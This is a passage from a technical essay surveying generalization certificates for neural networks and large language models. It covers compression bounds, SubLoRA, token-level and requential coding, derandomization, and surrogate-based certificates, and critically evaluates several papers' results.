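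This arrangement resembles a data-dependent prior, but it doesn't use up any of the new task's examples. Pretraining on ImageNet lowered the certificate for CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 35.1%. Lotfi and colleagues got a smaller improvement on the digits by pretraining on photographs of house numbers.

For CIFAR-10, the file shrank only from 1.2 to 1.0 KB, even though the pretrained network was considerably larger than the one trained from scratch. Most of the gain came from a better fit, as the implied training error fell from 32% to 14%. A network trained on ImageNet can already detect shapes and textures that help to tell a cat from a truck. A few thousand bits can describe how to adapt these features to the new categories, whereas with random weights the same few thousand bits also have to encode the features themselves. If the two tasks have little in common, the required change may take no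 fewer bits to describe than one that starts from random weights.

The certificate puts an upper bound on the fine-tuned network's average error on new images like those in CIFAR-10. It is valid whether the pretrained network is good or bad. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that, as with a data-dependent prior, the bound constrains only the last step, here the fine-tuning, and not what the network learned from ImageNet. The bound also does not rule out flaws that the fine-tuned network may have inherited. If the pretrained network misclassifies some rare kind of image, the certificate reflects this only to the extent that such images appear in the CIFAR-10 sample and cause errors there.

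## Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. OpenAI's GPT-2 models have a vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of log₂ V, or 15.62 bits per token, so a certificate above that figure is vacuous.

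Three obstacles kept the compression bound from covering language models. It requires a bounded loss, but −log₂ p grows without limit as p approaches zero. It also requires independent examples, but each token of a text depends on the ones before it. Finally, the models have so many weights, often billions, that even a coarse encoding of them is a very large file.

### Bounding the loss

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dealt with the first obstacle, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess:

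p(token) = (1 − α)·p_model(token) + α/V.

No token then has a probability below α/V, and the loss stays within a range of

Δ = log₂( 1 + (1 − α)V/α )

bits. The margin of the square-root bound is proportional to this range. With α = 0.1, Δ is 18.8 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. With α = 0.01 it adds at most 0.015 bits, but Δ rises to 22.2. They searched a list of values for the best compromise.

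### Whole documents as examples

Their answer to the second obstacle was to treat each document as a single example, with the average loss per token as its score. If the documents are an i.i.d. sample, the tokens inside them can depend on each other in any way. For a model that a self-delimiting file of ℓ bits can rebuild, the bound is then

R(h) ≤ r(h) + Δ √( (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ),

where m is the number of documents. OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, has 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents. The smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million weights. Even at one bit per weight, the margin would be about 44 bits per token, almost three times the cost of guessing. A file of one million bits would bring it down to 3.9.

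To get files that short, Lotfi and colleagues combined the random subspace from their work on images with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning large models cheaply. LoRA keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, two thin matrices of rank 4 contain 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. The combined method, SubLoRA, generates those numbers in turn from a much shorter list w:

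θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw).

As before, θ₀ and P are random, so only w has to go into the file.

Lotfi and colleagues used SubLoRA to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, covering models with 124 to 849 million weights. Their best-known bound is 12.12 bits per token, which is the loss of a uniform choice among about 4,500 tokens. But compression severely damaged the models, which had a much higher validation loss than ordinary GPT-2 and produced ungrammatical text, including a sample that begins "th he the startedt at its, the a more be power and".

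### Single tokens as examples

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the number of documents in the bound with the number of tokens. Its proof doesn't require the tokens to be independent.

Fix a model h and go through the text from left to right. At each position, compare two numbers: the model's loss on the token that actually came next, and its average loss if that token were drawn again, given the same preceding text. The difference between them is zero on average, whatever came before. The running total of these differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where earlier results can influence the stakes but not the expected gain. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to such totals. Giving each model a share P(h) of δ, as in Langford's bound, then yields a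 limit that holds for all models at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

(1/m) Σ E[ −log₂ p_h(X_i | x_<i) | x_<i ] ≤ (1/m) Σ −log₂ p_h(x_i | x_<i) + Δ̂ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Here m is now the number of tokens, x_<i is the text before position i, x_i is the token that actually followed, and X_i is a fresh draw. For the 124-million-weight model at one bit per weight, the margin falls from 44 bits to 1.3 bits.

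Δ̂ is the root mean square of the loss ranges. These ranges differ from token to token because Lotfi and colleagues trained an extra output that sets α separately for each prediction. Azuma's inequality, as usually stated, requires constant ranges, but these depend on the text. Dividing δ among a short list of possible values of Δ̂ would fix this, and with billions of tokens the correction would be negligible.

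Token-level bounds leave room for less compressed models, so extreme compression did more harm than good. For models the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on OpenWebText, SubLoRA gave a token-level bound of 10.49 bits, while LoRA without the subspace gave 7.85. Monarch matrices, which build each weight matrix from two sparse ones, gave 7.65. The lowest bound, 7.61, came from a quantized version of OpenAI's released GPT-2 model, which writes fluent text.

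Quantization alone also gave non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta with up to 70 billion weights. Lotfi and colleagues used public versions with two bits per weight and computed the bounds on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The error rate in the table is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable prediction is wrong.

| Model | Text | Certificate, bits per token | Certificate, error rate |
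|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | OpenWebText | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber | 4.28 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Amber | 4.52 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber | 6.14 | 56.2% |

Uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token with GPT-2's vocabulary and 14.97 with LLaMA2's smaller one. The paper's main results list 6.39 bits for the largest model, but its complete results suggest that this figure belongs to the chat version.

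In both families, larger models predict text better but have worse certificates because their files are longer. At two bits per weight, the length of the file adds about 6 percentage points to the certified error rate of the 7-billion-weight model and about 20 points to that of the 70-billion-weight model. Estimating the training error on 10,000 randomly chosen tokens adds another 1.2 points, but running the models on all 1.2 trillion would take too much computation. Subtracting both additions from the certified error rates leaves training errors of roughly 40% for the smaller model and 35% for the larger. This 5-point improvement is smaller than the roughly 14 extra points that the larger model's file adds.

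The chat versions have looser certificates than the originals, for example 4.54 bits instead of 4.28 at 7 billion weights. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for dialogue hurts generalization on next-token prediction. But the files should be about equally long, so the difference must come mostly from a worse fit to web text rather than a wider gap between training and new data.

A bound of 7.6 bits can be judged against the same bound for Markov chains, which predict each token from counts of what followed the previous k tokens. The best chain, with k = 1, got 10.5 bits. Longer contexts made the table of counts so large that the bound rose to 15.3 for k = 2 and 22.4 for k = 4. For GPT-2 models restricted to the same contexts, the bound fell from 11.1 for k = 1 to 9.0 for k = 2 and 7.9 for k = 4. GPT-2's low bound therefore depends on regularities that a table of counts can't store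 compactly. SubLoRA's bound of 10.49 bits is no better than the one obtained by counting pairs of adjacent tokens.

### Which contexts the bound covers

The token-level theorem bounds the model's average loss when the contexts come from the training text and only the next token is resampled. It does not bound the loss on new documents, which contain contexts the model was not trained on. The document-level bound covers new documents but is looser.

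How much weaker the guarantee is depends on how uncertain the next token is. In the middle of a famous poem, only one continuation is possible, so a fresh draw gives the same token as the training text, and a model that has memorized the poem does equally well on both. If all text were like this, the left side of the inequality would equal the training loss and the bound would guarantee nothing new. At the start of a sentence, many tokens are possible, so a model that had merely memorized the one in the training text would have a high loss on a fresh draw.

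Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and argue that most contexts leave plenty of uncertainty about the next token. They used LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the process that generates text and found that its predictions had high entropy for many tokens, even several hundred tokens into a document. This evidence is indirect, because a model's prediction can have high entropy even when the context determines the next token. Checking this against real text is difficult because a context of several hundred tokens rarely occurs twice.

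They also estimated the controlled quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, again using fresh tokens from LLaMA2-7B. The estimates had a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other language tasks. But they compared only four sizes, and almost any measure that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly with accuracy.

For some uses, the contexts that matter are those in the training data. Biologists who design antibodies, for example, often start from a known sequence of amino acids and look for promising changes at particular positions. For a model with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, the certified upper bound on the loss was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

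The loss measures only how well a model predicts text, whichever contexts it covers. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) make this point in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, where they apply compression bounds to the verdicts of safety judges.

### A penalty that depends on the variance

The square-root bound charges for the full range of the loss, about 19 bits, even if the loss rarely comes near its maximum. In 2025, Marc Finzi and co-authors proved a token-level bound that takes the actual variation into account. As Qiu and colleagues restate it, with losses in nats, the bound for a model with smoothed predictions is

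R ≤ r + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C).

C is the complexity per token, essentially ℓ ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens D. Σ is computed from the training data and depends on how far the loss on each token differs from the loss expected under the model's own probabilities. In the older bound, with α = 0.1, the margin is about 9.2√C. In the new bound, the vocabulary size multiplies only C, which is much smaller than √C when the file is short relative to the data.

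Finzi and co-authors applied the bound to compute-optimal models, which get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. These models are usually trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so at b bits per weight, C is b ln 2/20, or 0.035b, for a model of any size. At four bits per weight, which they reached by quantization, C is 0.139. With GPT-2's vocabulary, C ln V is 1.50 nats and √(2C) is 0.53, so the gap between training loss and certificate is at least 2.0 nats, or 2.9 bits, before the variance term.

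If the number of bits per weight stays fixed, this part of the gap can't shrink, however large the model becomes. Σ doesn't remove the problem, since Finzi and co-authors found that it levels off at a constant. They extrapolated to a vanishing gap, arguing that the information in a model grows more slowly than its number of weights, but they had only an informal estimate of that information, not a code that could be used in the bound.

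### Recording the training run instead of the weights

Their estimate came from prequential coding, which goes back to work by Philip Dawid and Jorma Rissanen in 1984. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender uses the model to compress the first batch of training data, which takes log₂(1/p) bits if the model gives the batch probability p. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train their copies on it in the same way. They repeat this for every batch. At the end the receiver has the trained model, even though the sender never sent its weights.

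The length of this code doesn't depend on the number of weights, but the code includes every unpredictable detail of the training text. Suppose a model with 100 million weights trains on 2 billion tokens with an average loss of 4 bits per token. The file is then 8 billion bits long, or 80 bits per weight, while storing the weights at full precision takes only 32 bits each. The informal estimate subtracts the bits needed to encode the data with the finished model. The difference is a plausible measure of what the model has learned, but it can't serve as ℓ because no decoder can rebuild the model from a file of that length.

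Qiu and colleagues avoid paying for these details by training the model on text that it generates itself. In requential coding, a second model, the teacher, determines which of the generated texts the first model, the student, trains on. The teacher usually has the same architecture and trains on real data. Each step works as follows:

1. The student and a shared random seed produce a numbered list of candidate batches.
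2. The encoder compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the candidates and selects one, by a rule under which the selected batch has the same distribution as a sample from the teacher.
3. The encoder writes down the number of the selected batch.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the teacher trains on more real data.

The decoder needs only the untrained student, the seed and the list of numbers, not the teacher or the real data. It regenerates each selected batch and trains the student on it, which reproduces the weights exactly.

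The numbers are short when the two models agree. If their distributions are identical, the first candidate will do. Suppose instead that the teacher puts all its probability on one batch, to which the student gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. That batch will typically turn up after about 1,000 candidates, and a number of that size takes about 10 bits to write. In general, the average cost of a step is at most

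KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21

bits, where KL is the divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, KL(teacher‖student), in bits. For batches of half a million tokens the last two terms hardly matter, so the length of the file is roughly the sum of these divergences over the whole run.

Two refinements shorten the code. The first averages the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes random fluctuations that the student would otherwise have to follow. The second occasionally resets the teacher to the student's current state and trains it on real data until it regains its previous loss. The retrained teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was. This retraining takes extra computation but adds nothing to the file.

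Qiu and colleagues compared the requential and prequential codes on models with 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens, using two collections of web text and one of small images. The requential code was ten to a hundred times shorter per token. The complete requential file used less than four bits per weight on all three datasets, while the prequential file was longer than the uncompressed weights.

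### Larger models with shorter codes

The length of the requential code does not depend directly on the number of weights, so it can be used to test whether larger models contain more information. Qiu and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 247 million weights on OpenWebText and on images, and models of up to a billion weights on FineWeb, a larger collection of web text. Larger models needed fewer bits to match the final loss of the smallest one. The code for the largest models used well under one bit per weight, whereas quantization needs at least one. Ensembles that average the predictions of up to eight models also needed fewer bits as models were added.

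Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss earlier in training, before many selections have accumulated. They also use more computation per token. Qiu and colleagues think small models might compress better if the encoder could use as much computation on them, for instance if a larger model coded their training data.

Because of the shorter codes, certificates now improve with model size. On 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText, split into single characters, the certificate fell from 1.51 nats per character for the smallest model to 1.38 for the largest. Uniform guessing among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.56. With compute-optimal training, the gap between training loss and certificate was 0.26 nats at 247 million weights. By the formula above, a gap that small requires less than half a bit per weight. At four bits per weight, the gap would be at least 1.16 nats,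 even if quantization did not harm the model's predictions.

After excluding the smallest models, Qiu and colleagues found that the code length per weight of compute-optimal models fell as a power law in the number of weights, both on FineWeb and on images. If this trend continues, C will approach zero and the certified gap will vanish, but this prediction extrapolates from models with up to a billion weights.

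Qiu and colleagues describe the result as a bound on the expected loss on real test data, but the theorem they use averages over the contexts in the training sequence, just like the 2024 bound. Even if the gap vanished, the bound would therefore still apply to new tokens in the training contexts. The document-level bound can certify new documents, but it divides the code length by the number of documents. With the 8 million documents of OpenWebText, a file of 100 million bits is far too long to give a non-vacuous bound.

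They also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the complexity penalty rose faster, so the certificate was lowest after about one pass through the data. They take this as a prediction that the model gradually overfits. A bound based on quantization could not have shown this, because the length of the quantized file barely changes as training continues. But a rising upper limit does not prove that the test loss rises. The requential code can only grow during training, even when the model forgets something it learned earlier, so on repeated data the certificate has to get worse once the training loss falls too slowly to offset that growth.

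### The student and its unwritten file

A requential certificate covers the student, not the teacher that trained on real data. Certifying an existing model therefore requires training a student to imitate it and accepting any loss of quality. Quantization can start from finished weights, but the requential code length is known only after the student has been trained. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training if the teacher has to be trained as well.

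Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the file without producing it. They draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the same distribution as selecting it from the student's candidates, and add up the KL divergences. Producing the file would require finding each batch among the candidates, which would take about 2^KL attempts per step. If the code for a model with 100 million weights came to one bit per weight, spread over the roughly 3,800 batches in 2 billion tokens, each batch would take about 26,000 bits and the encoder would have to examine some 2^26,000 candidates to find it. Splitting the batches into small blocks makes the search faster but the file longer.

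The bound requires only that a short file exists, even if no one can find it. But the file's length must be close to the calculated average. For a model with 100 million weights trained on FineWeb, Qiu and colleagues estimate a 99% probability that the file is less than 1% longer than that average.

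## From the certified network to the deployed one

Most of the certificates described so far cover a noisy version, a compressed version or an imitation of the network people would use. Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% bound, for example, applies to a stochastic network and not to the more accurate ordinary network they trained first. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, point out that randomness alone can make a predictor unusable. A patient awaiting a breast cancer diagnosis needs an answer that doesn't change with each draw of the weights.

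### The average and the mean

The obvious network to deploy is the one with its weights set to the posterior's mean, without the noise. It often makes fewer errors than the noisy versions, but the bound doesn't apply to it.

Suppose the inputs are numbers x and the correct label is the sign of x. The network has one weight w and outputs (w² − 0.0001)·x. It classifies every input correctly if w is more than 0.01 from zero, and incorrectly if w is closer. Let the posterior be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A draw lands within 0.01 of zero with probability 0.8%, so the stochastic network's risk is 0.8%. The mean network has w = 0, so its risk is 100%.

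A low average risk limits how many draws from the posterior can be bad. By Markov's inequality, at most a tenth of the posterior can have a risk of ten times the average or more. But the posterior mean is a single point with probability zero, so its risk doesn't affect the average, however high it is.

### Majority votes

One way to get a fixed answer is to let the posterior vote, choosing for each input the label that most of the networks give. If the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of the posterior is wrong there too. The stochastic network's risk is therefore at least half of the vote's, which gives

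R(vote) ≤ 2R(Q).

For the digit classifier, the certificate doubles to 32.2%. The factor of two is a worst case, in which barely more than half the networks are wrong whenever the vote is wrong, and every network is right on all other inputs. Votes usually make fewer errors than the average voter because individual errors partly cancel, but the bound has to hold even when they don't.

Leblanc and Germain start from an exact relation. For any predictor h, let a be the posterior's average error rate on the inputs that h gets right, and b its average error rate on those that h gets wrong. Then R(Q) = a(1 − R(h)) + b·R(h), and if a and b differ,

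R(h) = (R(Q) − a)/(b − a).

For a vote, b is at least 1/2 and a is at least 0, which gives the factor of two. Tighter lower bounds on a and b reduce this factor. With three equally weighted voters, for example, a wrong vote requires at least two wrong voters, so b is at least 2/3 and the factor falls to 1.5. In Leblanc and Germain's experiments, the certificates for single classifiers were up to twice as tight as those from standard methods, though sometimes with lower accuracy. Their votes combine finitely many classifiers, whereas the posterior of a neural network has infinitely many voters, and evaluating even a few hundred of them multiplies the computation needed for every prediction.

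For a linear classifier with a normal posterior, the mean classifier and the vote agree on every input, because the noise is as likely to raise the output as to lower it. The factor-two bound therefore also covers the mean classifier. This need not hold for deep networks, which are not linear in their weights. In the example above, the mean classifier is wrong on every input even though the vote is always right. Bernstein (2023), in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, revived the idea of a Bayes point machine, a single classifier that approximates the vote. He showed that the networks that fit a training set concentrate on such a machine as their width and normalized margin both go to infinity. The normalized margin measures how decisively a network fits the labels, relative to the size of its weights. This result is a reason to prefer wide networks with large normalized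 margins, but it does not certify any particular network.

### One draw from the posterior

Another option is to draw one network from the posterior and keep it. "Disintegrated" PAC-Bayes bounds cover this case. Fix a training procedure that turns a sample into a posterior Q, draw the sample, and then draw one network h from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over both draws,

kl( r(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ [ ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

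The bound for a single network h drawn from Q replaces the KL divergence with the log ratio of the posterior and prior densities at h. The average of this log ratio over Q is the KL divergence. The proof applies Markov's inequality once, to the sample and the draw together. For the digit classifier with 471,000 weights, the log ratio averages 5,144 nats, and its standard deviation is at most about 100 nats if no posterior variance exceeds the prior's. A single drawn network with a training error of 2.8% would therefore typically get a certificate of about 16%, almost the same as the stochastic network's.

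The first network drawn has to be the one deployed, because choosing the best of several requires dividing δ among them. The bound also holds for one training procedure rather than for all posteriors at once, because Q now appears in the quantity to which Markov's inequality is applied. It still doesn't cover the mean network, because that network wasn't drawn from Q.

Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022) observed in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* that ordinary training already draws the initial weights at random, and they use the distribution of those weights as the prior. For a given sample, gradient descent takes each starting point to a single end point, so it transforms the prior into a distribution over trained networks. The trained network is one draw from that distribution, with no added noise.

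To use the disintegrated bound, one needs the density of this distribution at the final weights. The density rises wherever neighbouring training paths converge. If training is a continuous flow from w₀ to w_T, the log ratio equals

ln( P(w₀)/P(w_T) ) + ∫ ΔC dt,

where ΔC is the sum of the second derivatives of the training objective C, added up along the path. The first term is large if training ends at weights that were improbable at the start. The second is large if the path runs along the bottom of steep valleys, and flat directions add nothing to it.

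But long training brings the paths closer together without limit. For gradient descent with step size η, each step adds ln(1/(1 − ηλ)) nats for a direction with curvature λ. The theorem allows ηλ up to 1/2, which adds 0.69 nats. Over 10,000 steps, one such direction adds 6,900 nats, more than the whole KL divergence of the digit classifier. With 55,000 examples, six such directions would raise the certified error above 50% even with no training errors, unless other terms offset them. Clerico and colleagues acknowledge that the bound diverges for long training and leave its tightness to future work.

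### Networks that tolerate noise

If noise in the weights hardly changes a network's outputs, the network and its noisy version have nearly the same risk, and one certificate covers both. This resilience to noise is easy to check on the training data but must be proved for new data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved it for ReLU networks in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*.

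Their proof works up the network layer by layer. It uses conditions under which noise has little effect. For instance, no unit's input can be close to zero, because a little noise could switch such a unit on or off. If these conditions hold in the lower layers for most new inputs, noise barely changes the values in the next layer. A PAC-Bayes bound on how often the noisy network violates that layer's conditions then also applies to the original network. The next layer's conditions therefore hold for most new inputs too, and the argument repeats one layer up. Each layer requires another use of the PAC-Bayes theorem, so the penalty grows with depth.

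The result covers the original network, but the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest absolute input to any unit on any training example, and in a real network some of these inputs are almost zero. For digit classifiers with 40 units per layer, the term containing this minimum would be about 100 without the worst half of the units, and about 10,000 without the worst 5% of the training images. The theorem requires including all units and images, and the actual term is orders of magnitude larger. The bound grows by a factor of about 1.57 per layer, while earlier bounds based on the size of the weights grow by 2.15, and at 28 layers it was the lowest of those compared. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that it is large in practice, and Clerico and colleagues call it vacuous.

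### Certifying through a surrogate

A certified model can also vouch for a different one if the two usually agree. Let f be the deployed network and h a surrogate with a certificate. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree. Hence

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr( f(x) ≠ h(x) ).

Measuring how often the certified and deployed networks disagree requires only unlabeled inputs that played no part in training either one. The binomial test bound turns the observed disagreement rate into an upper limit on the true rate. The combined guarantee fails with probability at most the sum of the failure probabilities of this bound and the PAC-Bayes bound.

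Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) applied this in *Bound to Disagree* to a convolutional digit classifier with 0.50% test error and a ResNet-18 with 5.84% test error on CIFAR-10. They set aside 10,800 digits and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement, and trained several kinds of surrogate on the rest. The certificates below are for the deployed networks, at 99% confidence.

| Surrogate | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
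|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Network trained on a selected subset (best of several methods) | 21.5% | 81.7% |
| Network trained on a subset grown step by step (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Stochastic network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |

The random subset does best because it was chosen without looking at the remaining labelled examples. Those examples therefore serve as a held-out test set for the surrogate, and its certificate is a plain test bound. If an algorithm selects the subset by examining the data, the bound must include a penalty for the selection. Held-out performance also accounts for most of the other good results. The compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate started from a network trained on half the data, and its file took up only 0.03 KB because the search for a good bound favoured surrogates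 that barely changed from that network. The stochastic surrogate's KL divergence from its learned prior was 1.6 nats.

This method cannot give the deployed network a better certificate than the surrogate's, however accurate the deployed network is. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate's test error was 15.0%, 9.1 points above the deployed network's, so the two must disagree on at least 9.1% of the test images. Adding the surrogate's error to this disagreement gives at least 24.1%, about four times the deployed network's error, before any statistical margin.

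The images set aside in these experiments had labels. Testing the deployed networks on them directly would give certificates of about 0.7% for the digits and 6.5% for CIFAR-10, assuming the same error rates as on the test set. The method is useful when fresh inputs are plentiful but fresh labels are not. The deployed network can then train on every labelled example, the same examples can certify the surrogate, and unlabelled inputs can be used to compare the two networks.

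The surrogate can also be trained to imitate the deployed network on the unlabelled inputs, but its complexity then counts twice in the bound. Bazinet and colleagues did this for two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and certified error rates below the 50% expected from guessing. They also bounded how often these models disagree with quantized copies of themselves. For some 4-bit copies the bound was about 2%, so replacing the original with such a copy can raise the error rate by at most about two percentage points. This guarantee doesn't require a certificate for either model.

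Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, built a surrogate for a language model by replacing a layer's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder's approximation, which combines a few features from a large dictionary. Their bound is the sum of the surrogate's loss, a penalty for the choice of features, and the average difference in loss between the surrogate and the original. For GPT-2 and the larger Gemma-2B, it became non-vacuous at about 50,000 held-out text sequences. Neither the language model nor the autoencoder had trained on these sequences, so the sequences also form an ordinary test set. With a loss range of 19 bits, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 0.1 bits for GPT-2 on that set. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that the Hoeffding bound is tighter, but defend their own as a way of linking generalization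 to sparse internal features.

### A bound for unmodified networks

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, present a bound that requires no noise, no surrogate and no held-out labels. They divide the input space into regions, chosen independently of the network and the training sample, and count the training examples in each. The bound is the training error plus a margin that depends on these counts. They computed it for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 645 million weights, and every bound was below 56%. For one network with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%, the bound was 40.1% with randomly placed regions and 30.0% with regions fitted to a separate set of images.

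However, the margin doesn't depend on what the network has learned. With randomly placed regions, it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. A lookup table that stores the training labels and gives wrong answers everywhere else would get a certificate of 36.65%, although its risk is close to 100%. The ImageNet network that fitted 95% of a million random labels would get a certificate of roughly 42%, but its true error is 99.9%. The theorem therefore can't be correct for networks trained on the sample, which is the case it is meant to cover.

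The proof mistakenly holds the trained network fixed and treats the training examples in each region as fresh draws, even though the network was fitted to them. This step would be valid for a network chosen before the sample was drawn, but then all 1.28 million training images would be a held-out test set, for which Hoeffding's margin is 0.1 percentage points.

### Certifying through the representation

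Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, also leave the deployed network unmodified, but they use held-out data openly. They divide the training set into five parts, or folds, and train an extra network on four of them. From this fold network they build a simple classifier that looks up the training images whose last-hidden-layer values are closest to a new image's and takes a majority vote of their labels. The certificate is the sum of upper limits on three quantities:

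1. the nearest-neighbour classifier's error on the held-out fold;
2. its disagreement with the fold network on the same fold;
3. the fold network's disagreement with the deployed network, trained on all five folds, on fresh unlabelled inputs.

This applies the surrogate inequality twice. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the measured values were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With the statistical margins included, the certificate was 12.4%, and the test error was 4.3%. For a ResNet-18 the certificate was 13.0%, compared with 17.4% from Bazinet and colleagues for the same architecture. On CIFAR-100 the best certificate was 44.6%, for a network with a test error of 19.4%. The certificates require an i.i.d. sample and a separate set of inputs from the same source. Göring and colleagues used the standard test images, without their labels, as the separate set.

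The certificate depends entirely on held-out performance, and the paper places its proof in that tradition. The nearest-neighbour classifier actually loosens the certificate. From the figures above, the fold network's error on the test images is at most 4.3% + 1.2% = 5.5%. If its error on the held-out fold is similar, testing the fold network directly on that fold would lower the ResNet-50's certificate to about 9%. Testing the deployed network on the labelled test images would give a certificate of about 4.7%.

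If the representation comes from a network trained on other data, only the first quantity remains, and the certificate covers the nearest-neighbour classifier. With features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, this gave 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet. Göring and colleagues also used labelled images from ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images for the same categories, to compute certificates for that dataset. The sample and the target therefore still match, although they describe this as extending the method to distribution shift. The margin grew from about 2.2 to 5.5 percentage points. The smaller number of evaluation images is enough to explain this increase, which they attribute to the harder setting.

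The nearest-neighbour classifier is more useful for diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues added noise to the weights of a ResNet-18, its accuracy fell to 67%, but a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same noisy representation still reached 84%. The final layer is therefore more fragile than the features it takes as input, which may be one reason certificates for noisy networks are loose. In another experiment, they trained networks on photographs of house numbers with a penalty that pushed apart the representations of images in the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level of random guessing. They conclude that keeping images of the same class close together is a cause of generalization and not just a result of it, although the penalty may also have damaged other useful properties of the representation.

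## Whether the bounds explain why networks generalize

Many of the tightest certificates depend on held-out tests, which show that a network generalizes but not why. Bounds with a fixed prior are better candidates for an explanation because they must account for everything the network learned from its training data. Whether they explain generalization depends on what counts as an explanation.

### What a true bound can leave unexplained

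Dziugaite and Roy hold that an explanation requires at least a non-vacuous bound. Many theorists believed that networks generalize because training keeps their weights small, and they supported this view with bounds based on Rademacher complexity. They knew these bounds were loose, but Dziugaite and Roy computed them for ReLU networks trained in the usual way and found that they were vacuous.

A non-vacuous bound is not enough to explain why a network generalizes. A held-out test gave Dziugaite and Roy's networks much lower error bounds than PAC-Bayes did, without explaining why they generalize.

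Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list five properties that an explanatory bound should have. It should be small and apply to the trained network without modification. It should vary with the network's width and depth as the gap between training and test error does. It should rise as more training labels are replaced with random ones, and shrink as fast as the gap does when the training set grows. They knew of no bound with all five properties.

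The requirement about modification matters because the person computing the certificate can make the complexity term small. Dziugaite and Roy optimized the bound itself, and Lotfi and colleagues trained their networks to be compressible. Dziugaite and Roy worked from the hypothesis that ordinary training finds a good solution only if a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds it. Their search found such volumes near the trained networks, but they left open whether ordinary training necessarily ends up in one. They suspected that it may do so only when the labels are almost fully predictable from the inputs. Lotfi and colleagues' certified networks differ more from the networks whose generalization needs explaining, because compression made them much less accurate.

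Another limitation follows from a distinction that Alquier draws between empirical and oracle bounds. An empirical bound takes the training error as an input and gives a certificate. An oracle bound compares the learned predictor with the best one available, and its margin is known before training. For a finite class, one follows from the other. Suppose we choose the predictor ĥ with the fewest errors on 55,000 examples from a class of a million, and let h* be the predictor in the class with the lowest risk. The finite-class bound puts R(ĥ) at most 1.2 percentage points above r(ĥ). By the choice of ĥ, r(ĥ) is at most r(h*), which Hoeffding's inequality puts at most 0.5 points above R(h*). With 90% confidence, then,

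R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 0.018.

We can't compute this limit because R(h*) is unknown. But we can use it to predict, before seeing the data, that learning will succeed if the class contains a good predictor.

The certificates for neural networks are all empirical. They show that a network generalizes once we have measured a low training error and a small KL divergence, but not that training will produce either. Alquier derives an oracle bound for models with d weights, a normal prior and a loss that varies smoothly with the weights. Its margin includes a term of about √(d ln n / 4n). For the digit classifier with 471,000 weights, this term alone is 4.8, or 480%, so this kind of general-purpose guarantee is still limited by the number of weights.

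### Changing the data and the architecture

If networks generalize because they have low complexity, changes to the data or architecture that harm generalization should raise the bound. Lotfi and colleagues tested this with their compression bounds.

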